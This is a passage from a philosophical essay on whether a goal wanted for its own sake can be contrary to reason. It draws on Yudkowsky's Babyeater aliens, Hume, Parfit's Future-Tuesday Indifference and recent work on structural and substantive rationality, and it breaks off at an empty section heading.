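# Can a goal itself be contrary to reason?

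## The claim about baby-eating, and what "contrary to reason" can mean

Whether a goal can be contrary to reason is a question in ethics and in the theory of practical reason, which studies reasoning about what to do and what to want. Nearly everyone agrees that people can make mistakes in pursuing a goal, as when a man who wants to get to Edinburgh boards the train to Cardiff. Philosophers disagree about whether the goal itself can be unreasonable when no such mistake is involved. Some hold that a person, or a creature quite unlike a person, can reason faultlessly from true beliefs and still be unreasonable because of what it wants. Others hold that practical reasoning starts from wants, and that reasoning can count against a want only by exposing an error about something else.

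Philosophers call something an end when someone wants it for its own sake, and a means when someone wants it as a way to get something else. Money is a means for most people, and relief from a headache is usually an end. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action or attitude. For example, the heat of a pan is a reason not to touch it. The reason a bridge fell down is a cause, not a normative reason. "Desirable" in this literature means worth wanting, not able to be wanted in the way that "visible" means able to be seen. People can want almost anything, including many things that are not worth wanting. An outcome is intrinsically desirable if it is worth wanting for its own sake.

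### The aliens and the veto

The example comes from *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence. He wrote it partly to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what moral claims mean, and what makes them true, without going beyond the natural world. In the first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets a species of crystalline, insect-like beings near an exploded star. The beings transmit a large archive, which shows the crew that the adults eat most of their young. A parent may spawn a hundred children, of whom one survives. "Babies" is a poor translation, because the children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. The crew still call the aliens "Babyeaters".

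The parents love these children, and they regard overcoming that love as the holiest of sacrifices. According to the ship's expert on alien psychology, the species took up farming early, penned its young together and could not feed them all. Each parent gained by adding more children to the pen, but the tribe as a whole did better if it thinned them out, so the tribes came to punish any parent who hid or spared a child. The emotions that enforced this rule later served for honour and friendship as well. In their language the word for "good" means to eat children, and a single symbol stands for both "wrong" and "mercy". They are intelligent enough to have starships, science and a theory of probability. They also gained the power to alter their bodies so that only one child would be born, but chose not to use it. When one officer wonders whether humans might convince them that they are mistaken,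 the ship's Confessor, who serves as its guardian of sanity, gently doubts that it works that way.

Part of the aliens' case for baby-eating concerns famine, and so treats the practice as a means to an end. They interest philosophers because they refuse the bodily remedy, which suggests that they would want the practice to continue even if hunger no longer required it.

Two years later, a critic used the story to object to a claim by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's theory of what "right" means, Chappell had insisted that morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. The critic replied that standards common to all sane human beings would be good enough, and asked why baby-eating aliens in another universe should have a veto over every human moral intuition. If moral standards are those that all fully reasonable agents share,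 and the Babyeaters are fully reasonable but don't share the standard against eating children, then that standard is not a moral one. A single fully reasonable species could rule out any other standard by not sharing it.

Chappell answered that the aliens need not count as fully reasonable. He wrote that there is no reason to want babies eaten for its own sake and, more strongly, that there is reason to want it not to happen, because the outcome is intrinsically undesirable. He concluded that agents with such a desire are, to that extent, contrary to reason. He added that this conclusion requires a substantive notion of reason, one that goes beyond instrumental rationality (taking suitable means to whatever ends one has).

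These three claims increase in strength. Imagine someone who wants, for its own sake, that the number of pebbles on a certain beach be even. Nothing counts in favour of wanting this, and nothing much counts against it. If the Babyeaters' goal were like that, a critic could say only that it was pointless. Calling the outcome undesirable requires facts that count against it, such as the children's terror. Criticising the desire requires the further assumption that facts which count against an outcome also count against wanting it, so that a creature who knows those facts and wants the outcome anyway is responding to them badly. Even then, the criticism applies only to that desire, and a Babyeater could still be an excellent astronomer. Chappell took the first two claims to be true and did not argue for them in that reply.

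His critic asked what sort of claim this was. Calling the aliens unreasonable might be a prediction that they will, for example, turn down profitable bargains or choose badly by their own standards, which would need evidence. Or Chappell might have redefined "reasonable" to include sharing human morals, which would make it a tautology that all reasonable agents share them. Chappell rejected both readings. He thought it obviously false that all intelligent agents would end up with human values. His claim was about what it is reasonable to want, and he held that neither observation nor definition settles that.

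Another participant imagined an agent that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in mile-high digits, leaving out the 137th. Telling this agent that the omission is arbitrary would seem useless, since listening would not serve its goals. Chappell replied that "maximises expected utility" (roughly, does what best serves one's goals given the odds) only describes an agent, while "irrational" criticises one, much as "foolish" and "crazy" do. He thought the ordinary concept indefinable and said he could not help anyone who lacked it. His reply is candid, but it gives such a person little help, and it would not have persuaded the best-known opponent of the idea that goals can be contrary to reason.

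### Hume's two exceptions

David Hume took the opposite view in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1739 and 1740. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the second book, he takes reason to be the power of discovering truth, either by demonstration, as in mathematics, or by learning from experience what causes what. A belief conflicts with truth when it represents the world as being a way it is not. But Hume thinks a passion (his word for emotions and desires alike) represents nothing, so it cannot conflict with truth. In his view, a man's anger no more refers to anything beyond itself than does his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall.

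People do call passions unreasonable, and Hume allows for this in two kinds of case. A passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child dreads a monster in the wardrobe. Or a person acting on a passion may misjudge causes and effects, and so choose means that will not achieve the end. His example is someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and who stops longing for it once he is convinced that he is wrong about the taste. Hume adds that even in these cases, strictly speaking, the judgment is unreasonable and the passion is not.

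Where there is no such error, Hume holds that the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a preference. On his view, a man does not go against reason if he prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or prefers what he admits to be his lesser good. Readers tend to forget the example of the stranger, but it shows that Hume is not arguing for selfishness, since he says that even extreme generosity is not contrary to reason.

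So do the Babyeaters. They know that the children exist and scream, and their pincers are sufficient for eating them. Hume also offers an explanation for the human conviction that reason must forbid this. He says that some desires are calm and disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for the operations of reason. One of his examples is kindness to children, which he considers originally implanted in human nature. On his account, someone who feels that reason itself rules out eating children is feeling a calm and very widespread passion.

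Hume's argument depends heavily on the premise that being contrary to reason is the same as contradicting a truth. Chappell objects that the aliens' desire goes against facts that count against it. A desire can do that without being a copy of anything. For example, a man might be terrified of a house spider while correctly believing that it cannot hurt him. His fear is neither true nor false, and he has made no error about spiders, but it is natural to call the fear out of proportion to the danger. Hume has to find a hidden false belief in him or else treat the fear as a mere nuisance. Hume's comparison of anger with height is also hard to accept, since people are normally angry at someone.

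His conclusion might survive without these premises, since Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot later defended related conclusions on other grounds. It is also more radical than the modern idea of instrumental rationality, with which people often confuse it. Someone who knows which means will work but can't be bothered to use them has made no false judgment, so neither of the two exceptions applies.

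### Fitting together, and responding to reasons

Chappell and Hume use "reason" differently, and recent work on rationality has terms for the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a person who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike. Her attitudes fail to fit together, which philosophers call a failure of structural rationality. A person who intends to gamble his life savings on a horse race may have perfectly consistent beliefs and intentions. But there are strong reasons against the bet and he is not responding to them, which is a failure of substantive rationality.

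We can spot the shopper's fault without knowing anything about her circumstances or whether the trip is worth making. The fault lies in the combination, so she can correct it either by setting off or by giving up on the groceries. Anyone who intends an end, believes that some means is necessary and does not intend that means has the same fault, whatever the end. To judge the gambler, by contrast, we have to know what he knows about his income, his family and the horse, and take a view on how much these things matter.

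A person can fail in both ways at once, or in only one. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although she gets no great pleasure from it, it serves no other purpose and she has better things to do. That already looks irrational. She also knows that she must keep track of the running total, but does not intend to. This is a different kind of fault. It can't be that she is ignoring a good reason to keep track, because a pointless count gives her no such reason.

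The same paper describes two brothers, Tom and Tim, who both believe against all the evidence that they are Superman, and that Superman can fly. Tom has tried to fly several times and believes that he can't, while Tim believes that he can. Tim's beliefs are more consistent than Tom's but, taken one by one, less well supported. Each brother is therefore more rational than the other in one sense, and we need the notions of both consistency and support to explain how. If Chappell is right about the Babyeaters, they are rather like Tim, because their outlook is consistent but built around something that has no support.

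Substantive rationality means responding correctly to the reasons that a person's evidence makes available to her, rather than to every reason there is or to whatever she happens to believe. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but nobody would call her irrational for eating it. Fogal and Worsnip give an example in which two people drink petrol, each believing it is gin and tonic. One ordered a gin and tonic in a bar, and what the barman served looks and smells like one. The other found the glass in a mechanic's garage, and it looks and smells like petrol. If only the facts or only the drinkers' beliefs mattered, the two would be equally rational. Yet most people would excuse only the drinker in the bar, who had good evidence that the glass contained gin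 and tonic.

Lois doesn't know about the salmonella, but the Babyeaters know what they are doing. Their own texts are clear that the children are sentient when the adults eat them. They could instead say in their defence that they know about the screaming but do not see that it counts against anything. For beliefs, at least, failing to see the weight of a fact is no excuse. Fogal and Worsnip imagine someone in August 2020 who looks at her evidence about the coming American election and becomes 95 per cent confident that Biden will be president. She honestly overrates her evidence, which does not support so much confidence. Her attitudes do not conflict with one another, but she is still less than perfectly rational. A Babyeater who knows the facts and gives them no weight would be in her position, provided that desires answer to reasons in the way that beliefs answer to evidence. A follower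 of Hume denies that they do. A mind like the Babyeaters' may also be unable to see how much the facts weigh.

### Who withholds the word

Some philosophers accept that people can respond to reasons but deny that doing so is rationality. T. M. Scanlon took this position in 1998, and Broome has defended it at length. One argument for it assumes that rationality depends only on the mind. Suppose Lois has a twin with exactly the same mental states, but Lois's fish is dangerous and her twin's is not. The two women have different reasons but are equally rational. According to the argument, being rational therefore cannot consist in responding to reasons. Benjamin Kiesewetter (2017) and Errol Lord (2018) reply that it can, if the relevant reasons are those that a person's evidence makes available, since Lois and her twin have the same evidence.

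Broome also appeals to plain English. He has called the substantive use of "rational" an invention of philosophers. He describes an agent who ought to do something but has good, misleading evidence that she ought not to, and asks whether any ordinary speaker would call it rational for her to do it. Fogal and Worsnip agree that none would. But they point out that this counts only against a theory on which rationality depends on all the facts, including those the agent cannot know, and they reject that theory too. They also note that Broome uses the substantive sense himself when he sets up the case, since he remarks that the agent's false belief is not irrational because good evidence supports it. And people call flat-earthers irrational without first checking whether their beliefs are consistent. This seems decisive as a reply about belief, but it does not show that ordinary speakers apply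 the word to ends, and the question about the Babyeaters concerns an end.

Fogal and Worsnip hold that both senses are genuine and that neither reduces to the other. According to Way's (2022) review of Worsnip's 2021 book *Fitting Things Together*, Worsnip counts immorality as a type of substantive irrationality, while admitting that people hesitate to call it that in ordinary language. By that standard, if it is immoral to want babies eaten, the aliens are irrational for wanting it. Way asks what makes substantive and structural irrationality two kinds of one thing. If the only link is that English has a single word for them, it is hard to see why Worsnip should care whether immorality falls under it. If the link is that both are grounds for criticism, then people must have reason to avoid incoherence, but Worsnip denies that structural rationality is a matter of reasons. Way suggests that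 the incoherence of a set of attitudes is itself a reason against having them together, in which case all rationality would be response to reasons.

Kiesewetter and Lord reach a similar conclusion by a more ambitious argument. They hold that whenever a person's attitudes clash, at least one of them must lack support from her available reasons. For example, no one can have sufficient evidence both that it is raining and that it is not. If this holds generally, incoherence needs no separate treatment, because it is only a sure sign that someone has failed to respond to her reasons.

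The grocery example is a problem for this view, however, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose the shopper's reasons permit the trip but don't require it. Then she can reasonably intend to go, believe on good evidence that going requires taking the bike, and not intend to take the bike. Each attitude is reasonable by itself, but together they conflict. Ralph Wedgwood would merge the two notions, because he thinks a person's evidence is part of her mind, so believing against it is already a conflict between mental states. Fogal and Worsnip disagree, citing an overconfident election-watcher whom it would be a stretch to call incoherent.

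The dispute over whether to call the Babyeaters irrational is mostly about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who withhold the label do not deny that there is an important question about what a person's reasons support on balance. Such a philosopher can say that the aliens have overwhelming reason not to want what they want, and Worsnip can call the same aliens irrational, without disagreeing about any feature of the case. They do disagree about other things, such as whether rationality depends on the mind alone, but those disagreements do not affect the verdict on eating children. The disagreement with Hume goes beyond the label, because he holds that reason gives no grounds to condemn a desire that rests on no false judgment. The charge that the desire is contrary to reason is therefore best taken to mean that the reasons within the agent's reach count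 decisively against it. Someone can accept or reject that charge without first deciding which side uses the word "rational" correctly.

### How ordinary speakers use the words

Chappell and Broome both claim to be using ordinary words in their ordinary sense, and psychologists have studied what that sense is. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked 239 online workers to write down the first three characteristics they thought of for people who behave rationally, and for people who behave reasonably. The answers overlapped considerably, and each word was among the most common descriptions of the other. But participants listed logic and the suppression of emotion more often for the rational person, and honesty, kindness and fairness more often for the reasonable one. In a second sample of 241, participants expected a rational person to search through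 all the alternatives for the best, and a reasonable person to settle for an option that was good enough.

The researchers then took the hundred nouns that most often follow "rational" and the hundred that most often follow "reasonable" in more than five billion words of online news, and had coders who did not know the hypothesis classify them. A third of the nouns after "rational" concerned the individual or something abstract, against 6 per cent of those after "reasonable". Nouns to do with circumstances or other people, such as "precaution", made up 4 per cent of those after "rational" and 40 per cent of those after "reasonable". The same contrast appeared in US Supreme Court opinions and in texts in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. It was weaker in American soap operas, where the difference in individual and abstract nouns (36 per cent against 23) was not statistically significant.

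Most of the experiments used economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player has ten dollars and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has to accept. Across three experiments, participants expected a reasonable person to give 7 to 20 per cent more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can cooperate or can defect for private gain. The 387 participants were almost evenly split over what a rational person would do, with 197 expecting defection and 190 expecting cooperation, but 303 of them expected a reasonable person to cooperate. Thinking about one of the words also had a small effect on people's own choices. In a group of 1,116, those who had first recalled a reasonable action offered $4.28 on average, and those who had recalled a rational one offered $3.96.

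Grossmann and colleagues repeated the word-association task and the Dictator Game with about 600 people in Pakistan. The difference in expected giving was clear among street merchants and among villagers who live largely by barter. It was smaller among bank managers and not statistically significant.

Some of this favours Broome. Ordinary speakers tend to associate "rational" with logic and with pursuing one's own preferences, so calling a consistent and clear-headed Babyeater "irrational" probably does conflict with ordinary English usage. "Unreasonable", the word Chappell used of the aliens, sounds better, but it fits less well than it seems to. The folk standard of reasonableness that Grossmann and colleagues describe has a lot to do with social norms, and a Babyeater who eats his children is obeying his society's strictest norm. His neighbours would find a merciful parent unreasonable.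 The games also didn't test how people judge an end wanted for its own sake. Participants judged how someone would divide ten dollars or draw on a common pool, where the goals are familiar and the only doubt is how far to consider the other party.

No survey of this kind could show what there is reason to want. If speakers everywhere began to call astrology reasonable, the evidence for it would be no better. Likewise, if they all declined to call the Babyeaters irrational, that would not change how strong a reason, if any, the children's screams give against eating them.

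## Describing the case so that only the goal is judged

Agents with strange goals usually have something else wrong with them, which makes it hard to tell whether the goal itself is contrary to reason. We might call a man unreasonable if he drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin, or if he drinks it to win money in a bet, but we would be reacting to a false belief in the first case and a bad bargain in the second. Neither case shows whether wanting something for its own sake can be unreasonable. To find that out, we need to describe an agent whose goal is the only thing left to criticise.

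The British philosopher Derek Parfit shows how to do this in *Rationality and Time*, where he asks whether it is irrational to care less about a pain merely because it is over. A patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of going to sleep, and his nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday without anaesthetic, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit thinks most people would hope for the ten hours. Normally, someone who suffered yesterday would remember it, and some memories of pain are themselves painful, whereas nobody remembers future pain. So the hospital in Parfit's story gives its patients a drug that erases the memory. Whether the pain is past or future, the patient has only a belief about it and a rough ability to imagine it. But a device that removes one distortion can easily introduce another, and some readers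 may distrust the drug, so a version without it matters just as much. In that version, Parfit compares five hours of pain yesterday with two hours yesterday and one still to come, and his preference does not change.

### False beliefs, further purposes and tastes

False beliefs are the easiest fault to remove, because we can simply stipulate that the agent knows the facts. Further purposes are harder to spot. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers people who feel an urge to jump when they stand at the edge of a precipice, although they have no wish to die. Some of them want to soar through the air, and he thinks this is worth wanting, since we can rationally envy birds. Only in the others might the urge be irrational. He also discusses a story about Japanese couples who leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy. It sounds absurd to kill yourself in order to end your own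 ecstasy. But Parfit says that this misdescribes the couples, who want their lives to end at the best point, before the ecstasy fades, and he does not find that clearly irrational. Even a whim can have something to be said for it. Thomas Nagel imagined a sudden desire for there to be parsley on the moon, which Parfit calls an excellent whim. (He thinks parsley in the sea would be a poor one.)

We can test whether a desire serves a further purpose by supposing that the agent has already achieved that purpose by other means, and asking whether he would still have the desire. Someone who wants to jump off a precipice so that he can fly like a bird would probably lose interest in jumping if he owned a hang-glider. Relief is an easy purpose to overlook. Parfit describes a claustrophobe who knows that he is in no danger but still badly wants to get out of an enclosed space. His desire may be irrational,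 but it makes him hate being there, which gives him a good reason to leave. Anyone who will be miserable until he gets what he wants has the same kind of reason to pursue it, however odd it is.

Parfit holds that tastes, in the sense of likings and dislikes for sensations, cannot be irrational, even when somebody likes a food that disgusts everyone else. He loves cold showers, which other people hate, and many people can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind other squeaks of much the same pitch. Chappell agrees, and he distinguishes tastes from preferences. For him, a taste is a fact about what an experience is like for someone, such as enjoying chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, while a preference is a ranking that a person endorses on reflection and tends to act on. "I prefer chocolate" can express either. The taste can't be criticised, but it affects what there is reason to prefer.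 Someone who enjoys chocolate more has good reason to prefer getting it. If he would rather get the flavour he likes less, and has no further purpose such as leaving the chocolate for a friend, he is probably confused or bears himself ill will.

Parfit also thinks that the charge of irrationality is most plausible at this second level. It is not irrational to find one experience more painful than another, but it may be irrational to prefer the more painful one when you have to undergo one of them. Someone with this preference might still have a reason for it. He may regard the worse pain as a penance, want to toughen himself, hope to strengthen his will by sticking to a hard choice, or believe that suffering brings wisdom. An example has to exclude all of these reasons so that only the preference itself is judged.

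### Future-Tuesday Indifference

Parfit's best-known attempt at such an example is a man who cares greatly, and equally, about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays. He is indifferent to pain or pleasure on any future Tuesday, though when a Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone would. He would therefore choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. Parfit calls this pattern Future-Tuesday Indifference.

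Most of Parfit's description of the man rules out faults other than the preference itself. The man knows that the operation will hurt much more if he has it on Tuesday, that he himself will suffer the pain, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He has no other belief that might justify his attitude, such as a belief that the pain would serve as penance or improve him. If we ask why he prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, the only answer is that the agony will be on a Tuesday. Parfit says that this is no reason, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. Parfit admits that he is stretching the word "irrational" to cover anything open to rational criticism, which comes in degrees. In ordinary use, the word is like "wicked", which people keep for extreme cases.

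One might reasonably doubt that anyone can judge a preference so bizarre, so Parfit compares it with a common one. Many people care less about a pain the further away it is, and knowingly put off a small pain even though it means a larger one later. He then imagines a cruder version, a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because at half weight the three weeks count as only one and a half. His reason is that the longer ordeal is more than a year away. Nobody is quite like this, but many people are a little like it, and Parfit thinks it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it comes in the fifty-third week and not the fifty-second. Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays also depends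 on an arbitrary difference in timing, and a stranger one.

### Three readings of the Tuesday case

Parfit says little about what Tuesdays are like for this man. Sharon Street, who holds that an agent's reasons depend on what that agent values, found two ways to fill in the story (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009). Chappell described both in a reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), and proposed a third.

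On one of Street's readings, the man's preferences flip at midnight. On Monday he happily books the agonising operation for Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he begins to care about the pain and regrets the booking. Street points out that the stages of his life then work against each other. The earlier stages try to make sure that the Tuesday stage suffers, if this will spare the rest some lesser pain, and the Tuesday stage tries to undo their plans. It is almost as if a new agent took over the body once a week. Chappell objects that this confuses the example, because we may wonder whether Monday's man is wronging Tuesday's. We might then disapprove of him for cruelty and mistake this for a judgment about his rationality.

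The midnight flip is still the reading closest to Parfit's words, since he says that the man cares in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. In *Parfit's Ethics*, a later introduction to Parfit's work, Chappell himself describes the man as knowing that he will regret his choice and not caring about the regret. Parfit tries to rule out the thought that two people are involved by stipulating that the man agrees it will be just as much him who suffers. Someone who accepts this can set morality aside and ask only whether the man has reason on Monday to care about the suffering.

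In Street's other reading, a creature called Indy has the same indifference to Tuesday pain every day of the week. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, his mind goes through regular cycles, and he feels detached from pain during periods that happen to fall on Tuesdays. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the searing pain of hot coals. Since Tuesday pains do not trouble Indy when they come, they do not trouble him beforehand or afterwards. Street argues that he is not so obviously irrational when we imagine him in detail.

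Chappell objects that Indy's detachment comes before any belief about what day it is. If we locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice one day that he had stopped minding his pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. The fault in the example is that his Tuesday pains feel different from his other pains, and this difference could explain his preference without reference to the day. He may simply want to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, as most of us would in his place.

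The reading that Chappell favours has neither complication. The man's psychology is the same all week, and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he wrongly believes that today is some other day, pain is as agonising for him as ever. Chappell then offers him a choice that involves an experience machine, an imaginary device that can produce any experience its operators like:

1. The operators wait until Tuesday, and the machine gives him the complete experience of intense suffering. If necessary they brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
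2. They wait until Wednesday, and the machine gives him moderate suffering.

By definition, a man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose intense suffering on Tuesday. Chappell asks whether Indy would make that choice. If Indy chooses Wednesday instead, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and had just never had to face any. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent to it, but he no longer seems reasonable, because he seemed so when he did not really suffer on Tuesdays, and this time he will.

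Street would lose little by accepting that Indy would choose Wednesday. Indy would no longer be an example of Future-Tuesday Indifference, but his case would still show that readers condemned Parfit's man before they knew what his Tuesdays were like. When Street filled in the details in one possible way, the fault disappeared. That is a reason to distrust quick verdicts on imaginary people, but it doesn't defend the man Chappell describes.

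To defend him, she would have to say that someone who knowingly chooses Tuesday is very strange to us but is making no mistake. This fits her view that reasons depend on what an agent values. Chappell offers no argument against it in his reply, saying only that genuine Future-Tuesday Indifference seems intuitively as irrational as ever.

She could also question the brainwashing, as some of Parfit's readers might question the amnesia drug. While the machine is running, the man thinks it is Wednesday, he is in agony, and he wants it to stop. So what he wants now conflicts with his earlier choice, which is the kind of conflict Chappell hoped to avoid. Chappell can reply that only a belief has changed and that the man's considered preferences are the same throughout. But suppose somebody tells him during his agony that it is really Tuesday. If the news makes the pain easier to bear, then pain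 does feel different when he knows it is Tuesday. If the news doesn't change how the pain feels, he must go on hating it while having no preference that it stop. The distinction between tastes and preferences allows for such a person, but it is hard to imagine being him.

### What could be wrong with an end

Even an example that isolates the goal tests only one sort of goal, and the standard examples differ in what their inventors thought was wrong with the goal. Some goals seem merely pointless. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a person who wants a saucer of mud for no particular reason, and Warren Quinn imagined one who wants to turn radios on for the sake of turning them on. Critics of Hume use these examples to argue that a desire does not by itself give someone a reason to act, because Quinn's character seems to have no reason at all to turn on another radio. Shemmer (2013) defends a view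 in Hume's tradition in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination* and observes that Humeans keep rejecting the examples because they do not share the critics' intuitions about them. John Rawls insisted that a plan of life built around counting blades of grass is not irrational, and James Lenman is similarly unpersuaded by the saucer of mud.

Part of this disagreement may come from incomplete descriptions. If the grass-counter enjoys counting, he has as good a reason to count as anyone has to do a crossword. To judge the goal alone, we need a case where he counts without enjoyment, "robotically", as Chappell puts it. Rawls's verdict is much easier to accept if the man enjoys counting than if he doesn't. But even without enjoyment he does no harm, and the worst we can say of his goal is that he has no reason to pursue it.

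Other ends would harm the person who has them. Parfit imagines someone who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time. He knows that he won't enjoy the pain, and that it won't ease his guilt or benefit him in any other way. He wants sensations he will intensely dislike and very much want to be without. Parfit thinks it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. By this standard, the man who wants pain is more irrational than the man with the radios.

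The man with Future-Tuesday Indifference is not quite in the same position, because he does not want pain. He is indifferent to it on one day of the week, and much of what seems crazy about him is that he minds it on the other six. Chappell points out that a demand to treat like cases alike applies only to combinations of desires, so it does not show that any single desire is irrational. The man could satisfy it by becoming indifferent to all future agony, which Chappell says would only compound his error. Whether he is inconsistent at all depends on how we read the case. But the charge that his concern is arbitrary is different from the claim that agony is worth avoiding, and only the second is about an end taken by itself.

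Arbitrariness is also the charge against Parfit's Within-a-Mile Altruist, who cares greatly about the well-being of everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. After a flood, he gives generously to neighbours within a mile and nothing to people a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares less about their suffering, not because he has adopted a policy to limit his charity. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, because the fact that a suffering stranger is just over a mile away is no reason to be less concerned about him. Yet in the same paragraph he says that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational".

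This is less perverse than it sounds, because Parfit is criticising the line. Someone who cares about nobody draws no line, and neither does a Babyeater who wants all babies eaten, wherever they live. A reader could therefore agree with everything Parfit says about Tuesdays and the mile and still deny that the Babyeater's goal is contrary to reason. In 1984, Parfit himself left open whether reason requires everyone to care about the needs of others.

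The step from harming oneself to harming others needs an argument too, because many people think it irrational to ruin your own life but merely wicked to ruin someone else's. The best objection to postponing a pain when that makes it worse is that a pain is no less painful for being further away. Parfit points out that a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. Anyone who says that it matters a great deal whose pain it is, but not when it comes, has to explain the difference. Parfit grants that there may be an explanation. His point therefore challenges people who call Future-Tuesday Indifference irrational but not the Babyeaters, but it does not refute them.

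Verdicts on pointless ends carry over even less well to the Babyeaters. Someone who agrees with Rawls about counting grass can consistently condemn the Babyeaters, because counting grass hurts nobody. And someone who cannot understand wanting a saucer of mud may still understand the Babyeaters, because honour and sacrifice are familiar reasons for doing terrible things.

### Four ways to want babies eaten

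"The Babyeaters want babies eaten" can describe several different creatures. Suppose first that they want this to prevent famine. Then we can criticise it as a means. If they believe that eating children is the only way to avoid starvation, they have overlooked the bodily remedy, and Hume allows us to call that kind of mistake about causes unreasonable. If they know about the remedy and want only to avoid famine, they should use it.

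Suppose instead that they eat babies for the taste. We can't criticise them for liking the flavour, any more than we could criticise someone for liking cold showers. Their goal is a pleasure, and a perfect imitation of the flavour would give them everything they wanted. Pleasures are usually worth wanting. We can criticise them for ranking a pleasant meal above a child's life, but then we are objecting to how much weight they give to something worth having.

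A Babyeater might also believe that the young feel nothing. This belief is false and someone should correct it, though he was not irrational to hold it if his evidence was good but misleading. Once he learns the truth, he may be horrified and stop. If he carries on without concern, his behavior did not depend much on the belief, and we have to ask what he wants.

Only a creature who wants babies eaten for its own sake tests Chappell's claim, and describing one takes care because it is easy to include other motives by accident. The coherent Babyeater, an imagined agent of this kind, knows that the children are sentient and terrified, and that they scream. He knows that there is plenty of food and that nobody needs to have a hundred children. He takes no pleasure in the taste and does not do it to earn his neighbours' respect. He would not be miserable if the practice ended, so, unlike the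 claustrophobe, he is not looking for relief. His preferences are consistent and do not change at midnight, and he makes no exception for his own children or for those born within a mile of his house.

The aliens in Yudkowsky's story do not clearly fit this description. If their goal is to sacrifice their love for the children, then eating the children may only be the form the sacrifice takes, and some other painful sacrifice might satisfy them. Their refusal of the bodily remedy does not show whether they care about the sacrifice or about the eating.

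The coherent Babyeater is also harder to judge than the aliens, because he is less like anyone we know. Shemmer raises a similar doubt about Parfit's man who wants future pain. He argues that intuitions come from limited experience, and that because a desire for pain gives most people no reason to pursue it, it isn't surprising that many think it could never give anyone a reason. One way to reduce this worry is to look for a familiar case that resembles the strange one, as Parfit did with Tuesdays. The closest human case to the coherent Babyeater may be a spiteful person who wants an enemy to suffer, and would be disappointed to learn that the enemy had moved abroad and was happy. But spite is usually a response to some injury, and the children have done nothing to the Babyeater.

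We stipulate that the coherent Babyeater's beliefs are true, but leave open whether his beliefs about what there is reason to want are true. He may think that eating babies is worth wanting for its own sake, as the aliens do when they call it good. If we stipulated that this belief was false, we would be assuming Chappell's conclusion, and if we stipulated that it was true, we would be assuming that Chappell is wrong. We have also stipulated that the Babyeater's preferences fit together, but we have not yet checked that they can.

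## Testing the goal for incoherence

A charge of incoherence is useful because people with opposed values can agree on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can both see that he contradicts himself, although they disagree about which belief he should drop. If the coherent Babyeater's attitudes conflicted in this way, we could criticise him without first settling how much the children's lives matter, and he might have to agree with us.

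### What has to fit with what

Philosophers argue about the exact wording, but most lists of coherence requirements include something like these:

- Do not hold beliefs that obviously contradict one another.
- Do not intend two things that you believe you cannot both do.
- If you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, intend the means.
- If you believe that you ought to do something, intend to do it.
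- If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C. (Preferences that obey this rule are transitive.)

Decision theorists usually add that preferences should be complete, which means that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This requirement is more doubtful, since someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music does not seem irrational. Decision theorists also add rules about gambles, such as that someone who prefers A to B should prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

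The rules for belief and intention do not apply straightforwardly to desire. Verdejo (2020), in *Norms for pure desire*, describes a broad Humean consensus that desires as such are free from rational constraints, and contrasts this with the thought that a rational person's attitudes, including desires, ought to cohere. Inconsistency between desires is often harmless. Someone who sees two strangers drowning and can reach only one may want each to live. He would be irrational if he intended to save both, but ceasing to care about one would not make him more rational. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, define ambivalence as unresolved inconsistent desire and argue that it is sometimes appropriate.

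Desires can still clash in other ways. Suppose an airline passenger badly wants to land on time and knows that a tailwind would help, but doesn't want a tailwind at all. His thinking has gone wrong, even though he can't control the wind. But this is a mismatch between an end and a means. When someone wants both things for their own sake, the clearest conflict occurs when his overall ranking of outcomes is circular. A single end can conflict only with itself, as when someone wants a door to be open and shut at the same time. Wanting babies to be eaten isn't contradictory in that way, because the Babyeaters regularly achieve it.

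### The two swaps

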